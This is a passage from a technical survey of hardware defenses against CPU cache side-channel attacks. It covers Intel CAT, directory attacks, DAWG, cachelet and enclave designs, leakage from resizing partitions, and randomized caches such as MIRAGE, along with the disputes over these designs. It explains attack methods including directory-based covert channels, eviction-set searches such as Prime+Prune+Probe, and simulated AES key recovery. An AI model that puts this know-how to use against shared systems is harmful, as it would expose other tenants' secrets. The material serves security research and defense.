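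All the cores in the region have to switch customers together. If one core switched early, two customers would briefly share the same ways, and one could spy on the other. Sprabery and colleagues therefore have one core coordinate the switch. It interrupts the other cores, waits until each has stopped running customer code, clears the cache, chooses the next customer and signals the others to continue. The two threads of a core always belong to the same customer, so both can safely run at once.

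Intel provides no instruction for clearing a single partition. One instruction clears the entire LLC, but that would disrupt everyone else on the server. Flushing a program's memory address by address took up to ten times as long as the program's turn on the processor. Sprabery and colleagues instead read a block of memory as large as the partition to replace its contents. They used this method to estimate the overhead, and note that a reliable version would require knowing how addresses map to the cache.

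In Sprabery and colleagues' test, the isolated region had two cores and 4 MB of cache, and every customer had enough work to keep the cores busy. Switching and clearing used up about 20% of the region's capacity. The reported loss for each customer was 9.82% with two customers and 1.68% with eight, but these figures appear to be percentage points of the region's total time. With a fifth of the capacity lost, the customers together get about a fifth less work done, however many there are.

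Separate file copies took up little extra space. With four customers, the copies added about 0.45 MB to a database container that used 7 MB, and 1.71 MB to a web server container that used 230 MB.

Sprabery and colleagues argued that their design removes cache side channels by construction, but they did not test it with an attack. At least one small leak remains under the strict definition of isolation. To save time, the system does not clear the cache if only one customer has work to do, so a customer who finds its old data still in the cache can conclude that nobody else has been running.

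### Attacking the directory instead

CATalyst and Sprabery's system both used processors with inclusive LLCs. On the non-inclusive Skylake-SP, an attacker has to go through the coherence directory to reach a victim's private cache. *Attack Directories, Not Caches* (Yan, Sprabery and colleagues, 2019) showed that this attack works in practice.

On the Skylake processor that Yan and colleagues tested, about 12 accesses to well-chosen addresses were enough to push another core's line out of its private cache and into the LLC. About 21 pushed it out to main memory. The second-level cache has 16 ways and the LLC has 11, so together they could have held 27 such lines, but the directory had room for fewer. The team identified this mismatch as the root cause.

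CAT doesn't help here because its masks apply to the LLC's data, not to the directory entries for lines in private caches. Suppose an attacker and a victim have separate LLC ways, as in the example above. The attack can still work:

1. The attacker loads enough lines to fill one directory set.
2. To make room, the hardware removes the victim's entry from that set and moves the victim's line from its private cache to the LLC. The line goes into the victim's own ways, as CAT requires.
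3. The victim uses the line again. The line returns to the private cache and needs a directory entry, so the hardware removes one of the attacker's entries.
4. The attacker times its lines and finds that one has become slow.

The two never compete for an LLC way, but the attacker still learns that the victim used the line.

Yan and colleagues suggested that chip makers could divide the directory the way CAT divides the cache, which implied that CAT alone was not enough. Experts still disagreed. Wieczorkiewicz and colleagues note that a later paper by some of the same researchers still listed CATalyst as a defense, and that another group had turned to attacking the TLB because they believed CAT protected the caches. Because of this confusion, Wieczorkiewicz and colleagues tested CAT directly.

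### The test with CAT turned on

Wieczorkiewicz and colleagues ran two virtual machines on separate cores of a Xeon Platinum 8175M, a Skylake server processor, under Xen 4.12. The machines shared no memory. One sent data and the other tried to receive it, so the test involved a covert channel rather than theft of a secret. The receiver's CAT mask was 0x7F0 and the sender's was 0x00F.

The sender sent a 1 by repeatedly loading lines that all needed entries in one directory set, and a 0 by doing nothing. The receiver kept its own lines in the same set and timed its accesses to them to see whether the sender had pushed any out. Each side needed only one core, because a core's second-level cache can hold 16 such lines while the directory set has only 12 entries for them. The effect became visible at seven accesses and reliable at 16.

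With CAT on, the attack failed at first. The program that searched for eviction sets was set to fill 11 ways in each LLC set, but the receiver now had only seven and the sender four. Once the researchers corrected the number of ways for each, the search worked again, though it took 10–20% longer. The channel then had the same speed and quality as without CAT.

Its error rate depended on how fast the sender went. The last column below is a rough estimate of how much usable information got through, assuming that each error flipped a bit at random:

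| Raw speed | Error rate | Usable information (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 Kb/s | 3% | 12 Kb/s |
| 30 Kb/s | 4% | 23 Kb/s |
| 60 Kb/s | 40% | 2 Kb/s |

The fastest setting was therefore the least useful. At 23 Kb/s, sending a 2,048-bit encryption key would take about a tenth of a second.

A side channel would be harder to exploit. This sender loaded the same few lines repeatedly for thousands of cycles per bit, whereas a real victim might use a sensitive line only once in that time. The test therefore does not show how much of a key an attacker could steal while CAT is on. But CAT did nothing to reduce the competition for directory entries that Yan and colleagues used for spying.

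The attack relied on large pages, which let a virtual machine control all the bits of the set number. A provider could withhold large pages, but that would slow down its customers' programs, and attackers could still find eviction sets with more effort. Wieczorkiewicz and colleagues also mention keeping memory that contains secrets out of the cache. This works only if developers know where the secrets are, and it makes every access to them slow. A more general solution is to divide the directory in hardware, as the SecDir design by Yan and colleagues does.

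### What CAT still blocks

On Xeons older than Skylake-SP, the inclusive LLC also tracks which lines are in private caches, so CAT's masks cover that record too. If tenants on these processors share no memory and have separate ways, CAT should stop conflict and occupancy attacks on the LLC. The Xeon E5 v4 offered the best combination, with an inclusive cache and sixteen classes of service.

On later Xeons, CAT still prevents one tenant from directly evicting another's data from the LLC. The 2024 test provided some evidence of this, because the two virtual machines could search for eviction sets at the same time without disturbing each other when CAT was on. This helps performance and blocks an attacker who looks only at the LLC's data, but it offers little protection against one who knows about the directory.

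In the 2024 test, the privileged virtual machine that manages Xen kept the default mask of 0x7FF, which let it use all 11 ways and therefore evict either customer's data. If one customer can trigger work in that machine, another might be able to detect the effect, so a careful provider would have to give the management software its own ways too.

Intel does not present CAT as a security feature. According to Wieczorkiewicz and colleagues, Intel confirmed that CAT "is not intended as a mitigation against LLC side-channels." The current specification (Intel, 2025) lists uses such as protecting important virtual machines from noisy neighbors, reducing packet loss in networks and helping industrial robots respond on time. Intel uses "isolation" in these documents to mean protection from slowdowns.

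Intel acknowledges that on the Xeon Scalable family, which includes Skylake-SP, CAT might not restrict where new cache lines go "under certain conditions", and discusses this as a performance issue. An occasional line in the wrong cache way has little effect on average speed, but in a security partition it would be a leak, and an attacker might learn how to cause it.

### Similar controls from AMD and Arm

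AMD's equivalent is called Platform Quality of Service. Linux controls it through the same interface as Intel's feature, according to the kernel documentation (Yu, Luck and Shivappa, 2016). AMD offers it to make performance predictable, which the industry calls "quality of service".

Arm's version, Memory System Resource Partitioning and Monitoring (MPAM), attaches a partition number to each memory request. Caches and memory controllers can use this number to limit how much of a resource each partition gets. Arm lets chip makers decide which parts of a chip support these limits, so the protection varies between products. Like Intel and AMD, Arm designed its controls to manage performance.

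Directories are a weak point on some Arm processors too. *Attack Directories on ARM big.LITTLE Processors* describes an attack on chips that have fast cores and slower, more efficient ones in separate clusters. These chips lack the inclusive shared cache that conflict attacks between cores usually need, but the researchers could still evict data from other cores, including those in the other cluster, by filling the snoop filter. Using MPAM to divide only the cached data would not stop this attack.

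## What do hardware partitions designed for security add?

Like CAT, caches designed for security give each tenant its own places in the cache, but their designers also try to close the gaps CAT leaves. Besides leaving the directory unprotected, CAT lets tenants hit on lines in each other's ways and may let them share the records that the hardware uses to choose which line to evict. A cache with 11 or 16 ways also has too few for a busy server.

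### Leaks through the replacement records

When a set is full, the hardware tries to evict a line that hasn't been used recently. Recording the exact order of use would take a lot of storage, so many caches keep a rough record called pseudo-LRU (pseudo-least recently used). *Composable Cachelets* (Townley, Arıkan and colleagues, 2022) explains how it works.

In a simplified set with four ways, tenant A may fill ways 0 to 2 and tenant B may fill only way 3. The hardware keeps three bits for this set. One bit points to the left pair of ways (0 and 1) or the right pair (2 and 3), and each pair has a bit that points to one of its two ways. After each access, the hardware sets the bits to point away from the way just used. It follows the bits to choose which line to evict.

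Suppose A uses way 0, so the top bit points to the right pair. If A then brings in a new line, it replaces the line in way 2, because A isn't allowed to fill way 3. But if B uses its line in way 3 first, the top bit points back to the left pair, and A's new line goes into way 1. By timing accesses to its own lines, A can find out which one was evicted and therefore whether B used the set, even though both tenants have kept to their own ways.

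*Bespoke Cache Enclaves* (Saileshwar, Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2021) counts CATalyst among the designs with this weakness. No one can evict its protected pages, but a hit on one of them can still change the replacement records.

### DAWG: separate hits and separate records

DAWG (Dynamically Allocated Way Guard), which researchers at MIT proposed in 2018, also divides the cache by ways. Like CAT, it uses a mask for each tenant, but it applies the mask to hits as well as to new lines. A tenant with ways 0 to 3 gets a hit only if the line is in one of those four ways. DAWG also keeps separate replacement records for each tenant, so one tenant's accesses never affect which line another tenant loses.

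This stops Flush+Reload even when tenants share a library, because each tenant gets its own cached copy and an attacker's reload cannot find the victim's copy. The operating system still has to stop tenants from sharing writable memory. When it copies data from a program into its own memory, it has to read from the program's partition and write to its own.

Saileshwar and colleagues, who developed a competing design, simulated DAWG on a 16-core processor with a 32 MB, 16-way LLC. They ran one program on each core and gave each program one way. The programs ran 2.2% slower on average than with an undivided cache, and 8% slower in the worst case. Giving each program only one way is a hard test for DAWG, and programs with several ways each should slow down less.

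Spectre attacks use the cache to extract data that a processor accessed while guessing what to do next. According to Engadget's *MIT finds a smarter way to fight Spectre-style CPU attacks* (2018), DAWG needed very few changes to operating systems, and its developers hoped that companies such as Intel would adopt it. Adoption was not guaranteed, and customers could have faced a long wait even if it happened, because processors take a long time to develop.

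### Bespoke Cache Enclaves: up to 512 partitions

In a 32 MB cache with 16 ways, DAWG can separate at most 16 tenants and must give each one at least 2 MB, though many encryption programs need only a few kilobytes. Saileshwar and colleagues point out that servers may have 64 to 128 cores, and that a browser that isolates web pages from each other can start 50 to 100 processes.

Bespoke Cache Enclaves divides the cache by sets, as page coloring does, but the hardware chooses the set, so a tenant's data can be on any physical page. The 32 MB cache consists of 512 clusters, each with 64 sets of 16 ways, or 64 KB. A tenant can have any number of clusters, anywhere in the cache.

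Suppose a tenant has three clusters, numbers 7, 200 and 431, and reads the line 15,625 from the earlier example. The hardware finds the right set in three steps:

1. A hash function turns the line's address into a number from 0 to 2, which selects one of the tenant's three clusters. Suppose the result is 2.
2. One small table shows where the tenant's list of clusters begins, and another holds the list itself. Entry 2 on the list is cluster 431.
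3. The lowest six bits of the line number select a set within the cluster. Dividing 15,625 by 64 leaves a remainder of 9, so the line goes into set 431 × 64 + 9 = 27,593.

All tenants share the tables, so lookups that took longer for some tenants than others could create a new side channel. The designers therefore made every lookup take two cycles.

The hash function was harder to design. Taking the address modulo three would spread the lines evenly, but this takes tens of cycles in hardware. A faster method takes two bits of the address, which give a number from 0 to 3, and flips both bits if the number is 3. Both 0 and 3 then lead to cluster 0, so it gets half of the lines while the other two clusters get a quarter each.

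Saileshwar and colleagues instead compute five random-looking hashes at once and use the first valid result. They flip the bits only if all five results are invalid, which should happen for about one line in 4,000 with three clusters. In the worst case they found, the fullest cluster received 0.3% more lines than the average.

The simulation compared three ways of dividing the same cache equally among 16 programs:

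| | DAWG | Page coloring | Bespoke Cache Enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most partitions possible | 16 | 512 | 512 |
| Smallest partition | 2 MB | 64 KB | 64 KB |
| Cache share tied to memory share | No | Yes | No |
| Increase in LLC misses | 6.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Average slowdown | 2.2% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Bespoke Cache Enclaves causes about as many misses as page coloring, which reaches 512 colors because the simulated cache has no slice hash. Bespoke Cache Enclaves is slower, though, because finding the set adds an estimated three cycles to every LLC access. It also needs about 2 KB of new tables and nine more bits of address information per line, which together add less than 2% to the cache's storage.

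The benefit of flexible sizes can be larger than these averages. In one test, a program that benefits greatly from cache space ran beside 15 copies of PageRank, a graph algorithm that hardly benefits. DAWG had to give each program 2 MB. With Bespoke Cache Enclaves, each copy of PageRank got 0.5 MB and the other program got the remaining 24.5 MB. That program ran up to 40% faster than with DAWG, and the speed of PageRank changed by less than 2%.

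Saileshwar and colleagues exclude competition for the cache's ports and the chip's internal connections from their threat model. They also don't discuss a separate coherence directory like the one on Skylake-SP, which a chip maker would have to partition too.

### Composable Cachelets: partitions without a trusted operating system

DAWG relies on the operating system to set the masks correctly. That is a problem for programs that use Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) to keep secrets in an enclave, a region of memory that even the operating system cannot read. SGX is supposed to protect these secrets when an attacker controls the operating system, so the hardware itself has to keep the cache partitions separate.

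Composable Cachelets, the design by Townley and colleagues, divides the cache by both sets and ways into 32 KB pieces called cachelets. In the simulated 8 MB LLC, which has 8,192 sets of 16 ways, each cachelet covers 512 neighboring sets in one way.

The hardware keeps a list of free cachelets. When a program creates an enclave, the hardware takes one or more cachelets off the list and enters them in a table for that enclave. Because a cachelet leaves the list before an enclave can use it, two enclaves can never hold the same one. On each access, the highest bits of the set number select an entry in the enclave's table, and the hardware replaces those bits with the location of the cachelet, so the enclave's cachelets work like a single small cache even if they are far apart. When the enclave ends, the hardware clears its cachelets and returns them to the list.

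If the list runs out, the operating system can take cachelets from an enclave that isn't running. A malicious operating system might remove one cachelet and check whether the enclave slows down, which would show that the enclave was using that cachelet. To prevent this, the hardware replaces the missing cachelet before the enclave resumes and clears all of the enclave's other cachelets.

The overhead estimate assumes 64 cachelets, so at most 64 enclaves can have private cache space at once. Each enclave can use up to 16 cachelets. The added hardware takes up 0.84% of the processor's area, nearly all of it for four extra bits of address information per cache line.

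The slowdown depends mostly on the size of the partition. Compared with having the whole 8 MB cache, programs from the SPEC 2017 benchmarks ran at these speeds:

| Partition size | Average slowdown |
|---|---|
| 512 KB | 5.9% |
| 2 MB | 1.45% |
| 4 MB | 0.6% |

At 512 KB (16 cachelets of 32 KB), the worst-affected program lost 23.5% of its speed. The larger partitions would need wider cachelets, or more of them than the cost estimate seems to allow. But enclaves are meant for small pieces of sensitive code, and most of the encryption programs tested lost little speed with only 256 KB.

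Townley and colleagues also proved that, in a mathematical model of the design, an attacker observes the same things whatever secret an enclave holds. The proof assumes that no enclave changes the size of its partition during the run.

### HybCache: protecting only selected programs

*HybCache* (2019), by Dessouky, Frassetto and Sadeghi, protects only programs that handle secrets, because most code handles none. Ordinary programs use the whole cache as usual. Protected programs use only a few ways of each set, and the hardware treats these ways as one pool in which a line can go anywhere. It evicts lines from the pool at random, so an attacker cannot build an eviction set for a particular address. Protected programs ran 3.5–5% slower, and other programs did not slow down.

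This divides the cache only partially, because ordinary programs can also fill the protected programs' ways. Saileshwar and colleagues note that occupancy attacks therefore still work. The pool also suits small caches better than an LLC, because the hardware must search the whole pool on every access.

HybCache uses a hardware version of its design to estimate its size, but the speed figures for all four designs come from simulations. Simulations can show how many extra misses a partition causes, but the estimated slowdown also depends on guesses about how many cycles the new circuits would add. Simulations also leave out undocumented hardware behavior, such as the unexpected behavior of the directory under CAT.

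### What a change of size reveals

Many systems avoid the waste of fixed partitions by measuring demand and moving cache space to the tenants that would benefit most, but this creates a new side channel. Suppose a program reads through a 4 MB array only if a secret bit is 1. If the bit is 1, the system enlarges the program's partition and shrinks a neighbor's. The neighbor can detect the loss by timing its own accesses, and so learn the bit.

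The leak can be measured in bits. If the system chooses among several sizes and the probability of each is *p*, one decision reveals on average:

leak = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

With two equally likely sizes, the leak is one bit. If the system picks one of them 90% of the time, the leak falls to 0.47 bits because the choice is easier to predict. With nine equally likely sizes, the leak is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, so a system that made this choice every millisecond could leak up to about 3,200 bits per second.

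The time at which a partition changes size can also leak information. *Untangle* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program whose partition is equally likely to grow or stay the same, so seeing which happens reveals one bit. If the partition grows, it does so at one of two equally likely times, which reveals another bit. Since it grows only half the time, the total leakage is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 bits on average.

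### Limiting the leak

SecDCP (Secure Dynamic Cache Partitioning, 2016) ranks programs by how sensitive they are. It sizes cache partitions using only the demand of the less sensitive programs, so a change in size reveals nothing about the more sensitive ones. Zhao and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for programs that distrust each other equally. Two cloud customers, for example, each want protection from the other, and neither would agree to be ranked as less sensitive.

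Untangle treats all tenants alike. It first keeps secrets from affecting the partition size it chooses. Developers or analysis tools mark the instructions that depend on secrets, and Untangle ignores those instructions when it measures demand. It also makes its decisions after a fixed number of unmarked instructions, such as every eight million, instead of at fixed times. Otherwise, a secret that slowed the program down could change how far the program had got when Untangle measured its demand.

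The timing of each change can still leak information, because it shows how quickly the program is running. Untangle reduces this leak by waiting at least a millisecond between decisions and delaying each change by a random time. It then calculates the highest rate at which data could leak, even if the victim were deliberately sending it. This rate is limited because sending more bits at once takes longer. A sender that chooses among delays of 1, 2, 3 and 4 milliseconds sends two bits in 2.5 milliseconds on average, or 800 bits per second. With eight delays, from 1 to 8 milliseconds, it sends three bits in 4.5 milliseconds on average, or only 667 bits per second.

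Each user sets a limit on the total leakage. Once a program's leakage reaches that limit, even over several runs, its partition can no longer change size. The program may then run more slowly, but it leaks nothing more by resizing its partition.

Zhao and colleagues simulated eight cores that shared a 16 MB LLC, with nine possible partition sizes. They compared Untangle with a conventional system that reconsidered the sizes every millisecond. In the four groups of programs that they report in most detail, both systems ran about 11–14% faster than fixed 2 MB partitions:

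| | Conventional resizing | Untangle |
|---|---|---|
| Leak per decision | 3.2 bits | 0.4–1.0 bits |
| Total leak per program | 638–1,084 bits | 39–96 bits |

Untangle leaked 78% less per decision on average, but both columns show upper limits, and the conventional figure assumes that all nine sizes are equally likely every time. Part of the improvement therefore comes from a more accurate estimate. The remaining leak is not negligible, since each simulated run covered only a fraction of a second of work. The leaked bits describe how fast the program ran and are not necessarily bits of a key, but leaking them would still violate a strict definition of isolation.

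The low figures also depend on how the neighbors behave. Untangle left the partition size unchanged in about 90% of its decisions, which an attacker cannot see. An attacker who keeps demanding cache space can force a visible change at every decision, which raises the limit on the leak to 3.8 bits per decision. The victim then reaches its total leakage limit sooner and loses the benefit of resizing, so a hostile neighbor can slow it down even though that limit still holds.

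## Do randomized caches stop cache attacks?

Randomized caches use a secret key to make eviction sets hard to find. Since 2018, attackers have repeatedly found faster ways to search for these sets, and designers have responded with new cache designs.

### CEASER: encrypted addresses

CEASER (2018) uses a key to encrypt each address and takes the set number from the result, so neighboring lines can end up in distant sets.

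An attacker can still find out by experiment which lines share a set. *MIRAGE* (Saileshwar and Qureshi, 2020) describes a simple method that starts with a large collection of lines that together evict a chosen target. The attacker removes one line at a time, putting it back if the rest no longer evict the target. The lines left at the end form an eviction set. The work grows with the square of the number of starting lines, so the method is slow enough for CEASER to change its key before the attacker finishes. After a key change, CEASER moves the cached lines to their new sets gradually, so it never has to empty the cache.

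Attackers then learned to discard lines in groups. An eviction set for a 16-way cache needs 16 lines. If the attacker divides the candidate lines into 17 groups, those 16 lines occupy at most 16 groups, so at least one group can be discarded in a single step, as Bhatla, Bhavsar and colleagues explain in *SoK* (2025). For an 8 MB cache with 131,072 lines, the number of accesses falls from roughly 131,072², or 17 billion, to roughly 131,072 × 16, or 2.1 million. These figures leave out constant factors, but CEASER would have to change its key far more often to stop the faster attack, and each change requires moving every line in the cache.

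CEASER's cipher also had a mathematical flaw. In *Systematic Analysis of Randomization-based Protected Cache Architectures*, Purnal, Giner and colleagues showed that it used only bit reordering and XOR, an operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. For such a cipher *E* with key *K*, any address *a* and any difference *d*:

*E*ₖ(*a* XOR *d*) = *E*ₖ(*a*) XOR *L*(*d*)

Because the function *L* does not depend on the key, *a* and *a* XOR *d* share a set under every key if *L*(*d*) is zero in the bits that form the set number. An attacker can calculate such differences in advance and build eviction sets without accessing memory, and changing the key does not prevent this. A cipher with nonlinear steps avoids this flaw. The results below assume that the cache uses a sound cipher.

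### A different mapping for each group of ways

CEASER-S (2019) divides the ways into groups, usually two, and gives each group its own key. A line has one possible set in each group, and the hardware picks a group at random when it loads the line. ScatterCache (2019) gives every way its own mapping.

In a 16-way cache with 8,192 sets, a random line has a 1 in 8,192 chance of sharing the target's set in a given group of ways. With two groups, the chance of sharing its set in both is 1 in 8,192², or about 1 in 67 million, so an attacker would have to search 4 GB of memory to expect to find one such line. With 16 separate mappings, one per way, finding a line that shares the target's set in all of them is practically impossible.

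The attacker therefore has to use lines that collide with the target in only one group. Suppose that in ScatterCache, one of the attacker's lines collides with the target only in way 5. The target is in way 5 one time in 16, and the hardware puts the attacker's line there one time in 16, so loading that line evicts the target with probability 1/256.

To improve the odds, the attacker can collect many such lines. If *G* lines are spread evenly over the 16 ways, *G*/16 of them collide with the target in whichever way it occupies. Each of these leaves the target in place with a probability of 15/16, so:

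probability of eviction = 1 − (15/16)^(*G*/16)

Sixteen lines can fill a set in an ordinary 16-way cache, but here they evict the target only 6% of the time. With 576 lines, the probability is 1 − (15/16)³⁶, or about 90%. With *P* mappings instead of 16, the exponent becomes *G*/*P*, which gives these sizes for a 16-way cache that evicts lines at random:

| Number of mappings | Lines for 50% | Lines for 90% | Lines for 95% |
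|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (CEASER) | 11 | 36 | 47 |
| 2 (CEASER-S) | 22 | 72 | 94 |
| 4 (CEASER-S) | 44 | 144 | 188 |
| 16 (ScatterCache) | 176 | 576 | 752 |

Separate mappings thus make eviction sets larger and less reliable, but an attacker who finds enough lines can still use them.

### Prime+Prune+Probe

Starting with a large collection and shrinking it works poorly when most lines collide with the target only occasionally. Purnal and colleagues instead start with an empty eviction set and add lines to it. Each round of their method, Prime+Prune+Probe, has four steps:

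1. **Prime.** The attacker loads many lines, for example half as many as the cache can hold.
2. **Prune.** Some of these lines evict each other, so the attacker loads them again, several times if necessary, and drops those that keep causing evictions. In the end, all the remaining lines are in the cache together.
3. **Wait.** The victim uses the target line, which may evict one of the attacker's lines.
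4. **Probe.** The attacker times its lines. If one is slow, the victim has evicted it, so it collides with the target and goes into the eviction set.

Without pruning, the attacker could not tell whether an eviction was caused by the victim or by one of the attacker's own lines. With random replacement, if the target is not already cached, the chance that a round succeeds equals the share of the cache that the attacker's lines fill. If 50,000 lines remain after pruning in a cache of 131,072, the chance is 38%, and collecting 576 lines takes about 1,500 rounds.

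The designers of CEASER-S considered only lines that collide in every group, and estimated that an attacker would succeed once in 68 years. Purnal and colleagues simulated an 8 MB version with two groups and found a 90% reliable eviction set after about 42 million accesses, or 320 per cache line. The designers had proposed changing the key after 100, 200 or 1,000 accesses per line. With the longest interval, the attacker would on average have 68% of the interval left to spy. The two shorter intervals still stopped the attack most of the time, but with a much smaller safety margin than the designers had calculated.

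Later work reduced that margin. Bhatla and colleagues report that another method, conflict testing, builds an eviction set of the same size with about a tenth as many cache accesses. If that ratio held for CEASER-S, the search would take about 32 accesses per line and finish well within the shortest interval.

ScatterCache's designers had allowed for partial collisions, but Prime+Prune+Probe took about a thousandth of the effort of their best attack. The designers had not specified how often the key should change. Purnal and colleagues calculated that a strongly idealized attacker, trying continuously, would get a good eviction set in about ten seconds if the key changed after 40 accesses per line, and in about two years if it changed after nine. At the faster rate, the cache would have to move a line for every nine accesses, which is a lot of extra work.

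They also simulated a complete attack on AES encryption that uses lookup tables. The attack recovered nearly all of the 64 key bits it targeted, half of the full key. It needed about 39,000 encryptions and an estimated 1.3 minutes against a cache with two groups and random replacement, and about 157,000 encryptions and seven minutes against one with a separate mapping for each way. Even the faster attack made 8.6 billion accesses, about 33,000 per cache line, so it would work only if the cache kept the same mapping key for far longer than any of the rekeying intervals proposed for CEASER-S.

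### MIRAGE: evicting from the whole cache

Saileshwar and Qureshi argue that all these designs share one weakness. When a new line arrives, the cache evicts a line from one of the few places the new line could go, so each eviction reveals something about the new line's address. MIRAGE instead evicts a random line from the whole cache, so an attacker whose line is evicted learns that another line was loaded but nothing about its address.

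MIRAGE stores the address records, called tags, separately from the data. Each tag has a pointer to its data, and each piece of data has a pointer back to its tag. Only the tags are grouped into sets, so the hardware can find a line without searching the whole cache, even though the line's data may be stored anywhere.

The tags are in two halves, each with its own secret mapping, and every set has some spare tags. When a new line arrives:

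1. The hardware calculates one possible set in each half.
2. It puts the new tag in the set with more free places, or picks one at random if they have the same number.
3. It evicts a random line from the whole cache, which frees space for the new data and also frees a tag somewhere else.

The cache has to evict a line from a particular set only if both sets that could hold the new line are full. Such a set conflict would give an attacker useful information, so the design is meant to make it extremely rare. In Saileshwar and Qureshi's 16 MB example, each set holds eight lines on average and has room for 14.

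Choosing the emptier set makes an enormous difference. With a random choice, a set conflict would occur about once in every 2,600 new lines, despite the six spare tags. With the emptier set, a set can grow from *N* lines to *N* + 1 only if the other possible set also has at least *N*. For nearly full sets, the probability *p* that a set holds a given number of lines is therefore approximately:

*p*(*N* + 1) = 8 ÷ (*N* + 1) × *p*(*N*)²

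Because of the square, each spare tag makes a full set much less likely than the one before. The probability that a set holds 14 lines is about 10⁻¹⁷. A conflict requires two such sets at once, so its probability is about (10⁻¹⁷)², or 10⁻³⁴:

| Spare tags per set | New lines per set conflict | Time, at one new line per nanosecond |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 nanosecond |
| 2 | 60 | 60 nanoseconds |
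| 4 | 2 × 10⁸ | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 2 years |
| 6 | 10³⁴ | 10¹⁷ years |

Saileshwar and Qureshi confirmed the figures for up to four spare tags by simulating the insertion of 10 trillion cache lines. The last two rows come from the formula, because no simulation could run long enough to produce a conflict.

The bound assumes that the two mappings are independent, behave as if perfectly random, and use keys that the attacker doesn't know. Otherwise, the analysis favors the attacker by assuming that the cache is always full and that a single conflict would break the defense, although the search methods known at the time needed at least a few hundred. MIRAGE normally doesn't have to change its keys, but if several conflicts occurred, it could treat them as a sign of an attack and choose new keys.

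The assumption of random mappings led to a dispute in 2023, which Cao and Saileshwar (2025) recount in *Yet Another Mirage of Breaking MIRAGE*. The paper *Are Randomized Caches Truly Random?* claimed to have caused set conflicts in MIRAGE. MIRAGE's designers traced the result to a faulty cipher in the test program and maintained that their bound still held. This is the designers' account, but it shows how much the bound depends on a correct cipher.

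MIRAGE also defends against Flush+Reload by storing a tenant number with each line. As in DAWG, tenants then get separate cached copies of shared read-only memory, but shared writable memory remains unprotected. Saileshwar and Qureshi estimated that MIRAGE causes a 2% slowdown and needs 17–20% more cache storage, mostly for the spare tags and pointers.

Maya, a 2024 variant, reduces the storage by selecting which lines to keep based partly on whether programs reuse them. According to its designers' figures, listed by Bhatla and colleagues, it uses 2% less storage than an ordinary cache and is about as fast.

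### Occupancy attacks on five designs

MIRAGE hides which line caused an eviction, but not that an eviction happened. Saileshwar and Qureshi acknowledge that an attacker can still count evictions to measure how much cache a victim uses, and exclude such attacks from their threat model. Chakraborty and colleagues used simulated 16 MB caches to test what attackers could do with this information.

SassCache, one of the five designs, builds on ScatterCache but limits each tenant to a secret, random subset of the cache lines. In the recommended setting, each tenant can reach about 63% of them. Two tenants' subsets overlap only partly, so neither can evict all of the other's data.

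The first test was a covert channel. The receiver loaded some lines, the sender loaded 1,000 lines to send a 0 or 2,000 to send a 1, and the receiver then counted how many of its lines were missing. With MIRAGE, the receiver needed 10,000 lines to tell a 0 from a 1, compared with 30,000 in an ordinary cache.

In the second test, the attacker filled 15% of the cache, recorded how many misses each program from the SPEC 2017 benchmarks caused, and later used these records to recognize which program was running.

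In the third and hardest test, the attacker tried to recover an AES key. It filled half the cache with its own data, let the victim encrypt one random message, and timed a pass through that data. After thousands of repetitions, it compared the timing patterns with those for a known key and ranked the 256 possible values of each key byte.

Chakraborty and colleagues measured the result by guessing entropy, the sum of log₂(rank of the correct value) over the 16 key bytes. A perfect attack ranks every correct value first and scores 0. If every correct value ranks fourth, the score is 16 × 2 = 32, a score they treated as low enough to try the remaining possibilities. Random ranking gives about 105 on average.

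| Design | Lines needed for the covert channel | Programs identified correctly | Guessing entropy after 12,000 encryptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cache | 30,000 | Not reported | Not reported |
| CEASER | More than 40,000 | 81.9% | Not reported |
| CEASER-S | 40,000 | 74.6% | Not reported |
| ScatterCache | 40,000 | 67.1% | 90.6 |
| MIRAGE | 10,000 | 86.1% | 30.1 |
| SassCache | Not tested | 13.5% | 108.4 |

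For MIRAGE, the researchers then recovered the whole key by trying the remaining candidates for about six hours on four servers. They concluded that MIRAGE is more vulnerable to occupancy attacks than an ordinary cache because every new line evicts a random existing one, even when the cache has empty space.

The covert channel result probably exaggerates this difference. The ordinary cache showed no evictions until the receiver had loaded 25,000 lines, which suggests it still had plenty of free space. On a busy server the cache is normally full, so a new line has to evict something in any design. The program identification test filled the cache first, but it gave no figure for an ordinary cache, so it doesn't show whether randomization made identification easier.

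### The dispute over the AES key

In August 2025, Cao and Saileshwar traced the recovery of the AES key to an error in the simulation. MIRAGE uses random numbers to decide which lines to evict, but the simulation reset the random number generator to the same starting value, 42, before every encryption. MIRAGE therefore evicted lines from the same sequence of places each time. When Cao and Saileshwar encrypted one message 100 times, the attacker's measurement was identical each time, which would not happen on a real chip.

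They then used a different starting value for each encryption. The attacker's times now varied by around 100,000 cycles, while the victim's activity changed them by only a few thousand. The patterns for the known key and the victim's key were no longer similar, and guessing entropy stayed above 90%, which they took as evidence that the attack had failed.

They also found that the simulated first-level data cache held 512 bytes, not the 512 KB stated in the paper. A cache that small makes AES fetch its tables from the LLC much more often than it would on a real processor. But the attack failed with random starting values whether this cache held 512 bytes or 64 KB, so the fixed starting value was the more important problem.

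The original researchers, Chakraborty, Mishra and colleagues (2025), responded in October with *Addendum*. They say that they chose the small first-level cache to save simulation time and that its size did not cause the leak. They also say that the key recovery is reproducible with the version of MIRAGE's code they used, and that Cao and Saileshwar reproduced it in a later revision of their paper.

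For the corrected version, the researchers compared timings for two AES keys and the same message. If the key made no difference, a difference in timing this large would arise by chance with a probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹², according to a statistical test. The timings therefore still depend on the key, but the researchers did not recover a key from them and left this for later work.

Telling two keys apart is much easier than recovering an unknown one. Averaging divides random variation by the square root of the number of measurements. If the victim's effect is 3,000 cycles and the random variation is 100,000, an attacker needs about 1,100 measurements, or (100,000 ÷ 3,000)², to reduce the variation to the size of the effect. Doing this for all 256 possible values of a key byte would take roughly 280,000 encryptions, 14 times the original attack's maximum. This rough estimate suggests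 that random evictions slow the attack down without ruling it out.

Neither side has shown a full key recovery from MIRAGE with properly random evictions, so the result from the original paper should not count against the design. The two sides also disagree less than the titles suggest, because Cao and Saileshwar accept that, in principle, every randomized cache without partitioning leaks some information through occupancy.

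### Which features actually help

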